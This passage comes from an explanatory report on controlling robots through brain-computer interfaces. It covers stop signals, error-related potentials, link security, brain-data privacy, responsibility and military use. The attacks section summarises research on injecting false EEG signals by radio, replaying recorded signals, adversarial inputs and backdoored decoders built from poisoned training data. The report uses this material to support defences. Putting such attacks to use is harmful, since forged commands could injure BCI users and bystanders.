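A separate signal could turn the robots' controls on and off. If the controls are on for only ten minutes in each hour, the 3.6 false commands per hour fall to 0.6. The user has to take a little time to switch the controls on at the start of each session and remember to switch them off afterward. If the switch depends on an unreliable brain signal, it may turn on by mistake and let false commands through again.

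Limits on speed and area don't depend on knowing what the user wanted, so they work even when the decoder is completely wrong. Halving a robot's speed halves the distance it covers before a late command arrives, though every journey takes twice as long. A boundary around the work area causes no delay unless the user needs to send a robot beyond it.

Having software do more of the task can also reduce errors and save time. People used the robotic arm that combined flickering options and eye signals to reach for a drink, grasp it and bring it to the mouth. When software shared control, the average number of commands fell from 28.9 to 9.4, and the average number of wrong ones from 2.25 to 0.35. The part the user guided took one minute instead of three. But as with the robot that chose between two cups, fewer wrong commands doesn't necessarily mean that the software will carry out an unusual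 request.

### Whether the brain signal should also stop the robots

A user who can stop the robots only by imagining a movement cannot stop them if the headset has slipped, the decoder has drifted, or the user is too tired to produce a clear signal. *On Error-Related Potentials During Sensorimotor-Based Brain-Computer Interface* notes that corrections made through the main interface are decoded as imperfectly as the original command. Reserving an imagined movement for corrections also uses up one of the few that a decoder can distinguish.

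A stop command should therefore have at least one route that doesn't depend on the brain recording. Users who can press a button or speak could stop the robots that way, and a carer could have a button too. The jaw signal in Stanford's NOIR system was much more reliable than its motor imagery, but it came through the same headset. A jaw signal could therefore still stop a robot if the decoder misread the user's imagery, but not if the headset's battery ran out.

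For users who can't move or speak reliably enough to use another signal, it may be safer to make the robots move only while the decoder keeps detecting "go". A lost signal would then stop the robots, and an isolated false command would move them only briefly. But the user would have to sustain the signal throughout the journey. If the decoder missed "go" in 10% of seconds, the robots would stop about every ten seconds unless the designer allowed short gaps. The robots should also stop by themselves when their sensors detect a person or an obstacle, since this takes no action from the user.

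### Using the brain's response to mistakes

When a user makes a mistake or sees a machine make one, the brain can produce a response called an error-related potential, without deliberate effort. In EEG, it typically appears as a dip followed by a peak, strongest near the top of the head, within about half a second of the mistake. A decoder trained on examples of correct and incorrect actions can check for this pattern while the user watches a robot.

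*Correcting Robot Mistakes in Real Time Using EEG Signals* (Salazar-Gomez, DelPreto and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment that used a participant's EEG to correct a robot called Baxter. A light showed the participant which of two objects was the right one. Baxter moved its arm sideways to indicate its choice, and a computer analysed the next 800 milliseconds of EEG. The computer took another 10 to 30 milliseconds to decide whether the participant had noticed an error. If it decided they had, Baxter switched to the other object before reaching forward.

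Twelve people took part, but only five controlled the robot in real time, and the researchers excluded one of those because he had been meditating. When they reanalysed the recordings from the other four, the detector was right in 64% of trials, compared with 56% when they shuffled the labels, so the EEG contained some information about the robot's mistakes.

The detector wasn't accurate enough to improve the robot's choices, though. The researchers had programmed Baxter to make the right first choice 70% of the time. With only two objects, a robot that switched whenever the detector reported an error would end up with the right object 64% of the time, less often than if it ignored the participant. The researchers had set the real-time detector to favour catching errors over avoiding false alarms. This makes sense when a missed error could injure someone, but it also makes the robot abandon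 more correct choices.

Participants' brain responses to the detector's mistakes were more promising. When the detector made a mistake, the participant saw Baxter do the opposite of what they wanted, and their brain response was about twice as large as to the robot's first error. In trials where Baxter had wrongly abandoned the right object, offline analysis identified this larger response with 87% accuracy. A robot could use it to switch back, although Salazar-Gomez and colleagues had not yet tested this in real time.

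### Newer results

Baxter's detector had the exact time at which the arm started to move, which made the response easier to find. A user steering a robot continuously may notice a mistake at any moment. Lopes-Dias, Sburlea and Müller-Putz tested detection during continuous control with 15 able-bodied people, who controlled a robotic arm by moving their own right hands. In 30% of trials the arm suddenly stopped and lifted by five centimetres, and the participant regained control if the computer detected an error-related potential.

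The computer caught the mistake without an earlier false alarm in 70% of these trials, usually within a second. It gave no false alarm in 86.8% of trials without a mistake, but those trials lasted only about two seconds, so false alarms came about four times a minute. The participants never noticed, because the researchers didn't let false alarms affect the robot. A robot that stopped at every one would have been very frustrating to use. The detector needed two positive readings in a row to raise an alarm, but the two readings shared 96% of their data, because each covered 450 milliseconds and began only 18 milliseconds after the last.

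Results were worse for people with spinal cord injuries. In *Online asynchronous detection of error-related potentials*, Lopes-Dias, Sburlea and colleagues (2020) used a detector trained on the earlier participants, so new users could start without a calibration session. It caught 46.9% of mistakes for eight people with spinal cord injuries and 56.4% for eight able-bodied people. Among trials without a mistake, 71.9% were free of false alarms in the injured group and 77.9% in the able-bodied group. Four of the eight injured participants showed no clear error-related potential. The group is too small to show how common this is, but the result is a reason not to assume that every user will produce a usable signal.

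The detector in *Customizing skills for assistive robotic manipulators, an inverse reinforcement learning approach* was also much more accurate when it examined the EEG at a known moment (83%) than when it ran continuously (70%). *Error-related potentials detection to enhance human-robot collaboration* (Achanccaray, Clodic and Roy, 2026) reviewed 13 studies and found average accuracies between 54% and 87.2%, all from laboratories. One study had tested error detection as an emergency stop for an industrial arm, but only on previously recorded EEG.

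The review also describes two experiments on error-related potentials, which became smaller when people did difficult mental arithmetic while controlling a robot and when they grew bored during a long task. This is worrying for anyone supervising a group of robots, because operators most need help catching mistakes when they are overloaded or bored.

### Why most alarms could be false

The robots in most of these experiments made mistakes in 20 to 35% of trials, because researchers need many examples of mistakes. A robot in everyday use would have to make far fewer, so false alarms could outnumber real ones, as in the earlier example of a workload monitor.

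Suppose a robot errs in 5% of its actions. The detector has 80% sensitivity, so it catches 80% of errors, and 80% specificity, so it stays silent after 80% of correct actions. This is what would happen over 1,000 actions:

| Robot's action | Number | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 50 | 40 |
| Correct | 950 | 190 |
| Total | 1,000 | 230 |

Only 40 of the 230 alarms (17%) are real. If the robot erred 30% of the time, as in several of the experiments, 63% of the same detector's alarms would be real. A detector that does well in the laboratory can therefore be of little use with a reliable robot.

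The robot's response to an alarm matters a great deal. If it had two options and switched to the other after every alarm, it would correct 40 mistakes but create 190 new ones, leaving 200 wrong actions, four times as many as without a detector. Pausing briefly would do much less harm, as long as stopping was safe.

*Closed-loop error damping in human BCI using pre-error motor cortex activity* (Gontier, Hockeimer and colleagues, 2026) describes an error detector trained on recordings from people with implants in the motor cortex. The paper defines an error as any period when a cursor moved away from its target. When the detector found an error, the computer reduced the cursor's speed to 30% of the decoded value. A false alarm therefore slowed the user down but didn't take away control.

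Three people used the system in real time. One improved on every measure, another completed more trials successfully, and the third already had good control, so had less to gain. All three found the task easier with the system. Slowing a cursor can make it easier to control even without error detection, but the researchers think this is unlikely to explain the results because the average speed often didn't change significantly. Applying the same slowdowns at random moments would be a more convincing check. One participant also finished faster with the system in a simulated task that required holding a cup still under an ice dispenser. This suggests the method could help with unwanted movement while a user tries to keep a robot still.

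Training a robot is another use that can tolerate false alarms. Kim (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control*, trained a simulated robotic arm to move a can past obstacles. The arm's software received a reward of 1 − *p* for each movement, where *p* was the estimated probability that a person had perceived an error. One false alarm has little effect on training if mistakes earn lower rewards on average. The trained arm performed about as well as one trained with carefully hand-designed rewards, even with some fairly weak error detectors. However, Kim replayed EEG that 12 people had produced while watching another robot, so the experiment doesn't show how people would respond to this arm as it learned.

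### Working out which robot made the mistake

An error-related potential may show that the user noticed a mistake, but it doesn't identify the robot responsible. Even with one device, it is hard to distinguish different kinds of mistake. *Error-Related Potentials in Reinforcement Learning-Based Brain-Machine Interfaces* describes a cursor experiment in which a decoder could detect the responses to two kinds of error but couldn't tell them apart.

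Suppose ten robots act at the same moment, each errs 5% of the time, and the user can somehow watch them all. The chance that at least one makes a mistake is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. If the detector still has 80% sensitivity and specificity, about 73% of its alarms are now real. But after an alarm, the chance that any particular robot made a mistake is only about 9%, so the alarm does little to identify which one to correct.

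The robots could take turns to act, so that the timing of the response showed which one had caused it. If each robot needed a one-second slot, ten robots could each act only once every ten seconds. An eye tracker could instead show which robot the user was looking at, but if the user glanced quickly between robots, the computer might still attribute the response to the wrong one. And if a robot made a mistake while the user was looking elsewhere, there would be no response to detect.

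Pausing all ten robots gives the user time to find the one that went wrong and correct it individually. But in this example the detector would give an alarm after 44% of the group's moves, so the robots would spend much of their time waiting.

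## Attacks on the link and the privacy of brain data

An operator's robots may also receive commands from someone else. A person who broke into the link could send the three waiting robots through the doorway, or stop them from responding to their operator at all. What an attacker could gain depends on the point of entry:

| Point of entry | What an attacker could gain | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
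| Headset | A way to feed false brain signals to the decoder | Laboratory attacks on three kinds of EEG device |
| Implant | Brain recordings, or control over the device's settings | Hypothetical for BCIs |
| Wireless link | A copy of the user's signals, and the chance to send them again later | Attacks on a BCI game |
| Decoder | Wrong commands, or a hidden trigger for a chosen command | Experiments with EEG decoders |
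| Software updates | Lasting control of the device | Hypothetical for BCIs |
| Robot network | Control of the robots without touching the brain link | Attacks on commercial robots |

An attack on the link can do more harm when the operator controls several robots, because they all accept commands from it. If the operator commands them as one unit, a single forged "forward" command moves the whole group. If the operator directs them individually, an attacker could redirect one robot while the operator is busy with another. In the earlier example of 13 robots that each work alone for 60 seconds, the operator might not notice for a minute.

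A forged command would look like the operator's own, because the robots' logs would show a valid instruction sent from the right computer while the operator was connected. Investigators might then blame the operator for an attack, or believe an operator who falsely blamed a hacker for their own careless order.

Attacking the robots directly may be easier, and a more secure headset would not prevent it. *Hacking Embodied AI* (2026), a report by the security company Recorded Future, says researchers have hijacked commercial robots over Bluetooth and shown that one robot can infect others nearby.

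### What researchers have done in the laboratory

The wires of an EEG headset can pick up radio signals as well as brain signals. In *Brain-Hack*, Armengol-Urpi, Kovacs and Sarma (2023) used radio signals to send false brain waves into three kinds of EEG device. They typed characters of their choice on a virtual keyboard, crashed a drone and made a meditation program report false mental states.

*Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods*, a review by Bagley, Rose and colleagues (2026), gives the range of this attack as about three metres and reports that it works through walls. The attacker needs no access to the BCI's software, and a strong enough signal can override the user's own. This is the clearest evidence that an outsider can take over a brain-controlled robot, although they have to get close to the operator.

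In *NERVE Attacks* (2026), Zahra Tarkhani, Anil Madhavapeddy and colleagues describe 17 new attacks on BCIs. They demonstrated some on a game from Cybathlon 2024, a competition for people with disabilities who use assistive technology. The game's three tasks involve a cursor, a wheelchair and a robotic arm, which tips over if a command is misread. According to Madhavapeddy's *Hitting a NERVE with attacks on AI-powered brain-computer interfaces* (2026), the team hijacked all three tasks in about eight seconds, using recorded or artificial brain signals.

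The recorded signals are a particular problem because they came from the user, so checking that they looked like that person's brain activity would not expose them. The artificial signals needed no recording of the user, and Madhavapeddy says language models can supply the neuroscience needed to produce them.

Other attacks target the decoder. An adversarial example is a recording with small changes chosen to make the decoder give the wrong output. *EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces Are Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks* (2020) acknowledges that such attacks are very difficult to carry out in practice. The attacker has to insert the changes between the filtering software and the decoder, know when each stretch of EEG begins, and make different changes for different electrodes.

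The paper proposes a simpler method, in which the attacker tampers with the decoder's training data. The decoder then works normally until a particular pattern in the signal triggers the attacker's chosen command. Bagley and colleagues report that this has worked with motor imagery, the P300 and flickering displays. An ordinary accuracy test would not reveal the tampering, because the decoder performs well on clean signals. Developers often train decoders on public EEG datasets, so an attacker might not need access to the user's own system. However, the 2020 paper left testing on real BCI hardware for future work.

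Mathematical guarantees can be misleading too. *When Certificates Fail* (Bindra, 2026) tested EEGNet, a neural network for decoding EEG. An attack cut the network's accuracy by 25.7%, yet it kept its robustness certificate, which is meant to show that small changes to the input can't affect the output too much. A buyer would learn more from the decoder's accuracy under attack than from its certificate.

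An attack on a workload monitor could also do harm without sending the robots a command. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Physiological Computing* (2021) warns that an attacker could make a drowsy driver look alert to an EEG monitor. In a robot team, the same kind of attack could make the software keep assigning robots to an already overloaded operator.

### Attacks on implants

Most of the evidence about attacks on implants is hypothetical. *Cyber Risks to Next-Gen Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Schroder, Sirbu and colleagues, 2025) describes how someone might attack a typical patient with a wireless implant, but the team did not attack a device. For example, a malicious update could take over the implant, or someone with a clinician's login could change its settings. If a patient had several implants that communicated by radio, a forged message from the main one could cause unwanted movement.

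The researchers expect most patients to face opportunistic attackers with little skill, and prominent people to face more targeted attacks. A soldier directing drones would presumably also face targeted attacks, since an enemy would have a strong reason to take over the link.

Schroder and colleagues also imagine an attack on millions of users that paralyses critical infrastructure. That is a reason to build in security early, but very few people have implants today.

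Nobody appears to have publicly confirmed an attack on a person using an implanted BCI. The OECD's AI incident monitor, which uses AI-written summaries, has an entry on NEO, a Chinese implant approved for sale in 2026, that mentions cybersecurity concerns but no actual harm (*China Approves World's First Commercial Brain-Computer Interface Implant*). Recorded Future's *Emerging Threats to Neurotechnology* cites one known vulnerability in a consumer brain-wave monitor, which could let an attacker disrupt its readings remotely. The company sells security services, so it would have reason to publicise any attack on an implant it knew of.

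This is only mildly reassuring, because so few users have meant few targets, and an attack might look like an ordinary fault. Bagley and colleagues point out that an attacker could degrade a decoder gradually, and that existing detection methods can't distinguish this from natural drift. The user would recalibrate the decoder and might never suspect an attack.

The possible damage also depends on what the implant controls. According to the OECD's *Neuralink's First Human Patient Acknowledges Hacking Risks* (2024), Noland Arbaugh was unconcerned because a hacker could only see his brain signals and gain minor control over his computer. That was reasonable for someone moving a cursor. If the implant could instruct an agent such as Grok, one forged sentence might set off a long series of actions. If it controlled a robot team, one forged command might move several machines.

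### Links that also stimulate the brain

An attacker can harm the operator of a recording-only BCI through the robots or the computer. If the BCI also stimulates the brain, the attacker can cause harm through the stimulation too. Pycroft (2016) warned of this risk, called "brainjacking", and noted that experts had breached the security of pacemakers and insulin pumps.

The most serious possibility is a seizure, in which large groups of neurons fire together. Bagley and colleagues argue that an attacker could cause one if the implant could produce the right kind of activity, and that a prolonged seizure could be fatal. Blocking stimulation can also be dangerous, because switching off an implant that controls a patient's tremors or seizures may bring them back.

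False sensations may be a more practical worry for someone controlling robots. If a robotic arm sends touch signals to its user's brain, an attacker could make the user feel a firm grip on a cup that the hand is barely holding, so the user would lift the cup and drop it. False signals could also make a pilot who steers by sensation, as in DARPA's flight-simulator experiment, send a drone the wrong way. Checks on the outgoing signal would not catch the attack, because the pilot's command would be genuine.

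An implant that stimulates the brain should have fixed limits on the strength and timing of its pulses, which no wireless command or software update can raise. These limits would also help with accidents, because some medicines make seizures more likely, and settings that were safe when the device was implanted may become less safe after a new prescription. The limits would not prevent false sensations of touch, which can be as gentle as real ones.

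It may also be hard to tell whether an attack caused a patient's symptoms. Doctors need to know how often a problem occurs in normal use before they can recognise an unusual number of cases. But Tu (2026), in *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces*, finds that implant studies have few participants and incomplete long-term monitoring, and treats stimulation as an additional source of risk.

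### Protecting the link and the robots

Authentication lets a robot check that a command came from an approved device. Each message should also carry a number that the robot accepts only once. Without that number, an attacker could record a valid "forward" command and resend it without knowing the secret key. If every robot has its own key, someone who steals one robot can't use its key to command the rest.

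Authentication has to cover people as well as devices. Schroder and colleagues recommend separate logins for viewing data and changing settings. A technician checking signal quality would then be unable to change the decoder. They also say the patient should always be able to block a login.

Encryption prevents an eavesdropper from reading the recordings, but it uses power, and an implant that uses too much can heat the surrounding tissue. Schroder and colleagues suggest concentrating on data that leaves the brain, since few attackers could get physical access to the implant. They cite HALO, a research design from 2020 that included encryption and used less than 15 milliwatts. The other seven devices in the same survey had no encryption, but the survey is too old to show whether current implants do.

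Sending less data would reduce the power needed for encryption. HALO has 96 recording channels, each taking 30,000 readings a second at 16 bits per reading, or about 46 million bits per second in total. If the implant instead sent an 8-bit count of the spikes on each channel 50 times a second, it would have 38,400 bits per second to encrypt, which is 1,200 times less. The implant would need some power to count the spikes, and the decoder would lose the detail in the original signal.

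Neither authentication nor encryption would stop the radio attack on EEG headsets. The false signal enters through the wires, so the headset would encrypt and sign it as if it came from the user's brain. Shielding the wires might help, and the computer could check for implausibly strong signals.

Updates need a digital signature, which lets the device check that the manufacturer issued the software and nobody has changed it since. Schroder and colleagues want these checks when the software is downloaded, transferred and installed, along with a way to return to the previous version if an update fails. Being able to go back matters for an implant designed to run for 12 to 15 years, because fixing a failed update might otherwise require surgery.

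A signature is less useful for a decoder that keeps learning from its user, because the manufacturer can't sign every small change. The system could keep an older copy of the decoder and compare it with the current one on a short test the user has done before. Developers can also train decoders on adversarial examples. *SAFE* (2026) describes a version of this method designed to improve accuracy on both normal and altered EEG. According to Madhavapeddy, however, some attacks still have no published defence, including those that shift the timing of the signal by a fraction of a second.

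Schroder and colleagues also propose letting patients switch off the implant's wireless connection, for example from a phone. They reason that the implant needs a connection only when it transfers data or changes settings. But someone controlling robots needs the local link the whole time, so separate switches for the internet connection and the robots would make more sense.

The phone is also a poor place for the only switch that controls the implant's power. An attacker might control the phone. A paralysed user may need the implant to operate the phone, so after switching the implant off, they might be unable to switch it back on or call for help. A physical switch that a carer can reach would avoid both problems.

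The speed limits and boundaries that protect against decoding errors also protect against forged commands, but an attacker will look for a way to change them. The robot should enforce them itself and refuse to change them over the link that carries the operator's commands. Any confirmation step should also be independent of that link, because someone who can forge a choice on the screen can probably forge the confirmation too.

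### What brain recordings reveal

An employer or armed force that owns the headset may have the recordings without hacking anything. Recorded Future expects companies to use brain monitoring in jobs that require sustained attention, such as flying aircraft or operating heavy machinery. *SoK* (Mandal and Saxena, 2023), a review of privacy risks from EEG headsets, reports that technology companies intend to use the headsets to detect workers' emotional state and mental condition.

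Bagley and colleagues describe studies that recognised people from their EEG recordings during different tasks and emotional states, so removing the names from a set of recordings does not make it anonymous. In principle, a headset could use the same patterns to check that the right operator was wearing it, but an operator could not replace stolen patterns the way they could a stolen password. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Neural Biomarker Identification Systems* (2026) treats this kind of authentication as a target for attack.

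Recordings can also show whether someone recognises what is on a screen. Bagley and colleagues cite research showing that an attacker could extract private information such as a PIN by displaying images and comparing the brain's responses. The attacker only needs to notice which image produces a different response, not decode a thought. An employer who controlled the operator's display could in principle use the method to test whether the operator recognised a particular person or document.

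But current headsets can't transcribe an operator's private thoughts. The EEG decoder that Ding and colleagues tested often picked the wrong finger, even with only three options and a cooperative participant. The speech decoders described earlier do much better, but they rely on implants, training sentences and a person who is trying to speak. An employer with an EEG headset has none of these, so it could not use the recordings to find out whether an operator planned to resign or disagreed with an order.

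Estimates of mental state are also less informative than they look. A rise in estimated workload might reflect a difficult job, fear or a bad night's sleep. An error-related potential might suggest that an operator noticed a robot's mistake, but its absence would prove very little, since some people produce no clear response. It would be unfair to discipline an operator on this evidence, especially if the headset had slipped during the recording.

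Brain recordings may reveal more in the future than they do now. Bagley and colleagues cite a study that decoded more than 50 kinds of mental process from brain scans that other researchers had archived for unrelated purposes. An operator who agrees to workload monitoring today can't know what software will be able to infer from the same recordings in ten years.

The safest approach is to keep very little brain data. A workload monitor could analyse the signal on the headset, send only an alert and delete the recording. This would make it harder to investigate an accident or improve the decoder, so an employer might keep a rolling recording of the last few minutes and save it only after an incident. GeekWeek reports that Neuralink changed its privacy policy in March 2025 to give patients full ownership of their data. Ownership may help a patient demand that the company delete a recording,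 but it can't recover a stolen copy.

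## Human control, responsibility and the law

If a robot injures someone, investigators will probably start with the operator, because the robot's log will contain a command from their brain-computer interface. But the decoder may have misread the signal, or software may have filled in most of the command. Whether it is fair to blame the operator depends on how much control they had over the robot.

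Meaningful human control is the requirement that a person understand what a machine does, direct it, be able to stop it, and be accountable for it. According to *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), the idea arose from concern about autonomous weapons that could operate over a large area for long periods without human supervision. *Meaningful human control* (2021) also applies it to automated cars and hiring software.

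### What a neural link adds to control

The operator has to know what the robots are doing. A link that only records brain activity doesn't help, because it carries information away from the operator. Better displays may help. Tyler and colleagues describe a study in which displays that showed depth improved remote operators' performance by 40%, and adding sound and vibration improved it further. An employer who wants better-informed operators should probably buy better displays before brain interfaces.

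The operator also needs time to judge. Suppose a drone sends a message that it will follow a car in four seconds unless the operator objects. The operator takes 1.5 seconds to notice the message, two to decide and one to press a button, so the objection arrives half a second late. A brain-computer interface that sent the objection in 0.2 seconds would be fast enough. But if three drones sent such messages at once, the operator wouldn't have time to consider them all, even with an instantaneous interface. The drones could instead wait for approval, which would slow the mission but wouldn't require a brain-computer interface.

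*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) divides the ability to change the outcome into causal power and self-control. An overseer has causal power if some available action would avert the risk, and self-control if they can perform that action. Someone sitting next to a stop button usually has both, but a BCI user whose only stop command is a brain signal may have causal power without self-control.

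*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) adds practical considerations, such as whether the overseer has permission to intervene and how much effort intervening takes. A paralysed user who finds every selection tiring may let a doubtful action go ahead because stopping it is too much work.

Someone must be responsible for what the robots do. *Meaningful human control* argues that a person's responsibility should match their ability and authority to control the system. If a company gives its operator half a second to veto an action, the operator should bear very little responsibility for it, regardless of the terms of their contract.

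*Don't blame me* (2026) describes a study in which people oversaw a drone that crashed. Those without a meaningful choice felt they knew less and had done less to cause the crash than those with one. This result is about how people felt, but their feelings seem reasonable. The paper recommends telling overseers clearly what they are responsible for, partly so that they don't become scapegoats.

*Meaningful Human Command* proposes replacing the idea of control with command, because requiring direct oversight of a machine's actions makes its autonomy less useful. This makes sense for large groups. The OFFSET commanders chose plays for about 100 robots and could not have overseen each one. But the same conditions should apply to the choice of play. A commander who orders robots to search a building without knowing what is in it, or without being able to call them back, has too little control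 over that order.

### Relying on automation and taking the blame

A veto is of little use if the operator has stopped watching. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while a safety driver sat at the wheel. Her job was to monitor the car and take over in an emergency. According to MIT Technology Review, the press first blamed Uber but within days had shifted its focus to the driver's distraction.

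Someone might stop paying attention to a machine that nearly always works correctly. If software makes one serious mistake in 1,000 actions, an operator who approves everything will be right 999 times, so careful checking will usually seem like wasted effort. But a single crash can't show how common this inattention is, and people can also trust automation too little.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 trusted a misleading reading and overruled a safety system that was working. A valve had jammed open and cooling water was draining away, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. Thinking there was too much water, they shut off pumps that the automatic safety system had correctly turned on, and over a third of the reactor's core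 melted. Advice to rely less on automation would not have helped them, since they had overruled an automatic system that was right.

Managers had ignored repeated problems with the plant's filters and had told workers to test valves in a way that saved time and money, but newspapers blamed human error. Elish calls an operator in this position a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Here the nearest person takes the blame, which protects the technology. Elish says this can happen by accident or on purpose. A company may therefore have a reason to keep a human operator who can do very little.

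A brain-computer interface could make the operator even easier to blame, because their own word may be the only evidence that they did not mean to give a command.

This doesn't excuse every operator. Someone who falls asleep while supervising robots has done something wrong, even if the display was poor. A fair test is whether a competent person could have stopped the robot with the same information and time. Investigators could put other trained operators through a simulation of the accident. If most of them also failed to stop the robot, the design would probably be at fault.

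### Whether a decoded signal is an intention

In *When Thinking is Doing*, Rainey, Maslen and Savulescu (2020) describe a hypothetical man, Bob, who controls a robotic arm by vividly imagining its movements. During an argument, the arm punches someone named Alex in the head, and Bob says he didn't intend it. Few people would believe him if he had used his own arm, but with the robotic arm he could well be telling the truth.

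Philosophers distinguish several kinds of intention. A distal intention is a plan to do something later, a proximal intention is an intention to do it now, and a motor intention guides the movement itself. Bob may have had any of these or none. He may have pictured the punch without wanting to throw it, and the decoder may have treated that mental image as a command.

Rainey and colleagues argue that there is a limit to how much control any BCI can give, however skilled its user. Someone who plans to make coffee later eventually gets up, but nothing obvious marks the moment when the plan becomes an action. Until researchers know what changes in the brain at that moment, a decoder can't reliably distinguish a plan from a decision to act.

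This may be too pessimistic. A designer can ask for a separate signal, such as tensing the jaw, that the user gives only when they want the action to happen now, so the decoder doesn't have to find the moment of decision in the brain activity. Rainey and colleagues consider extra checks but object that they could overburden users and prevent them from acting quickly. Those are serious drawbacks when catching a ball, but minor ones when a robot is about to move near a person.

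A decoded signal is therefore better treated as evidence of an intention than as the intention itself. Someone using motor imagery may imagine moving their left hand in order to turn a robot left. They are then attempting to turn the robot, even though they don't intend to move their hand. But the recording could look much the same if the image simply came into their head and they weren't attempting anything.

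Mehta (2025) argues in *Brain-Computer Interface tool use and the Contemplation Conundrum* that, on some theories, a movement made through a BCI can be voluntary yet unintentional. Mehta draws on a theory in which an action is intentional only if the person's intention accurately represents the movement and the person controls how it unfolds.

### Who should answer for the movement

Criminal law generally requires an act, which many legal definitions describe as a willed movement of the body. A BCI user can make a robot hit someone without moving. Rainey and colleagues cite Steinert and colleagues' argument that existing law may not count this as an act. They think it would be absurd if no BCI action were legally relevant, and want to broaden the definition of an act.

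A broader definition of a criminal act could bring private thoughts under the criminal law. One way to limit this would be to define the act as using the device. Someone who deliberately directed a robotic arm to punch another person would then have committed an act, while someone who only imagined the punch with the arm switched off would not.

*Brain–Computer Interfaces, Completely Locked-In State in Neurodegenerative Diseases, and End-of-Life Decisions* treats users as already legally responsible for misconduct they commit through a BCI, so on this view the law has no gap.

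The review *Ethical aspects of brain computer interfaces* describes a similar disagreement among ethicists. Some compare the user to a driver or a dog owner, who can be responsible for harm they didn't intend. Others would treat an unintended movement as a flaw in the device. The review cites a survey in which most BCI researchers held users responsible for actions carried out through the device. This view benefits people who build BCIs, but it may still be correct.

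A German survey also found strong support for holding users responsible, according to *Understanding Technology, Changing the World*. Users themselves apparently tend to deny responsibility when an action fails or causes harm. In the interviews described in *What is it like to use a BCI?*, users felt they had caused an action partly because the device did what they had in mind. Their denials could be self-serving, but they could also be accurate, because an unwanted movement is more likely to have come from a decoding error.

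The comparison with a dog owner works best for people who chose to take the risk. Rainey and colleagues point out that partial control makes a user less responsible for a particular mistake, but a user who knows that their control is partial may be reckless to use the device at all. They resolve this by asking whether the user needs the device. If Nina relies on a BCI wheelchair because of a disability and accidentally hits a bystander, they would blame her less than they would blame Rick, who uses one for fun.

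This seems right about blame, but the bystander has the same injury either way. Insurance could pay for treatment without anyone deciding how much blame Nina or Rick deserves. The distinction also leaves out people who use a BCI for work. A drone operator who has to wear a headset to keep their job may have no disability, but they aren't using it for fun either.

Miller's reply, *BCI-Mediated Behavior, Moral Luck, and Punishment*, describes two imaginary men, Terry and Barry, who each plan to push a business rival off a skyscraper at a later date. Terry has a crisis of conscience moments later and abandons the plan. Barry would also have abandoned his, but his BCI-controlled arms respond to the plan as if it were a command and push the rival off immediately. Barry knew that his arms could make this kind of error, so Miller compares the death to involuntary manslaughter. Yet the difference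 between the two men seems to be a matter of luck.

Miller considers whether Barry has a special duty to be careful about what he plans, but objects that this would require Barry to monitor his thoughts far more closely than other people do. Perhaps neither man deserves punishment, but then someone would have to explain why Barry should escape it for a death he could have foreseen. Miller doesn't choose between these answers. It also matters who supplied Barry with arms that could kill someone because of a plan he hadn't decided to carry out.

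### When software completes an ambiguous signal

Suppose a paralysed woman uses an implant to direct a robot that fetches things. She usually has tea at four o'clock. It is now four, and she is thinking of asking for tea once a visitor has crossed the kitchen. Her brain signal is ambiguous because it is only 1.5 times as likely to occur when she is giving the command as when she is just considering it.

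If the two possibilities were equally likely beforehand, the signal would make it 60% likely that she was asking for tea. But the software starts from 80%, based on her habits, so the signal raises its estimate to 86%. The robot acts on any estimate above 85%, so it sets off and breaks the visitor's ankle.

The woman planned to have tea later, but she didn't intend the robot to move when it did. The movement was not intentional by the conditions Mehta discusses, because her intention didn't represent that movement and she had no control over the robot's path. At most, she might have been able to stop the robot, but not if it reached the visitor in half a second.

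If the law defines an act as a willed movement of the body, she committed no act. But she would also have committed no act if she had deliberately sent the robot into the visitor, which is a good reason to change the definition. Rainey and colleagues' approach better explains why she deserves little blame: she needs the robot and had little control over what happened. Someone who used the same robot for fun would deserve more blame, even if the software behaved identically.

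Miller's argument raises the question of whether she could have foreseen the injury. If the robot had already set off too early twice that week, she might have had reason to switch it off while she had company. But unlike Barry, who was planning a murder, she only planned to have a cup of tea, so her plan itself gives no reason to blame her.

The company seems to bear most of the responsibility, because it let the robot move towards a person largely on the basis of the time of day. The signal alone was far below the threshold for action, and the company could have required a clearer signal whenever someone was in the way. That might change if the user had switched off such a safeguard after a clear warning.

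To establish this, investigators would need separate records of the decoder's output, the software's starting estimate and any attempt to stop the robot. If the log recorded only "fetch tea", it would look as though she had given a clear order. *Control and Ownership of Neuroprosthetic Speech* (Maslen and Rainey, 2020) examines a related problem with speech decoders, where a language model contributes to the words the user appears to have chosen.

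### Military use and the protection of civilians

RAND's *Brain-Computer Interfaces*, a 2020 study by Binnendijk, Marler and Bartels, considers military BCIs that could monitor a soldier's workload, control a drone swarm or link to a prosthetic limb. It calls for addressing policy, safety, legal and ethical issues before deployment. In Breaking Defense's *DoD Needs New Policies, Ethics for Brain-Computer Links* (2020), Marler said the technology had viable uses but needed much more work.

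More recent work treats military use as closer. *Neurotechnology in the Military Domain* (Mantellassi and Madziwa, 2025), a primer from the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), describes it as increasingly likely in the near future and notes that it has received less attention than civilian use. UNIDIR's conference report *Innovations Dialogue 2025* adds that military laboratories are exploring direct links between brains and uncrewed systems.

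In *Warfare at the speed of thought*, a post on the International Committee of the Red Cross blog, Gielas (2025) describes countries such as the United States and China as already field-testing BCIs. These tests may not involve soldiers controlling weapons by thought. A field test could use a headset that only monitors fatigue, and DARPA's best-known test of flying several aircraft with a BCI used a simulator.

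The law of armed conflict requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants. An operator using a brain-computer interface has the same duty as one using a joystick, but the interface creates new ways for a lawful decision to go wrong.

Suppose a soldier selects a target by looking at it, as participants selected robots in Mondada and colleagues' experiment. The soldier also has to look at people to tell whether they are civilians, so checking someone could select them as a target. If the system were 75% accurate, as in that experiment, a soldier who had correctly identified the only combatant among three people would still have a one in four chance of selecting a civilian.

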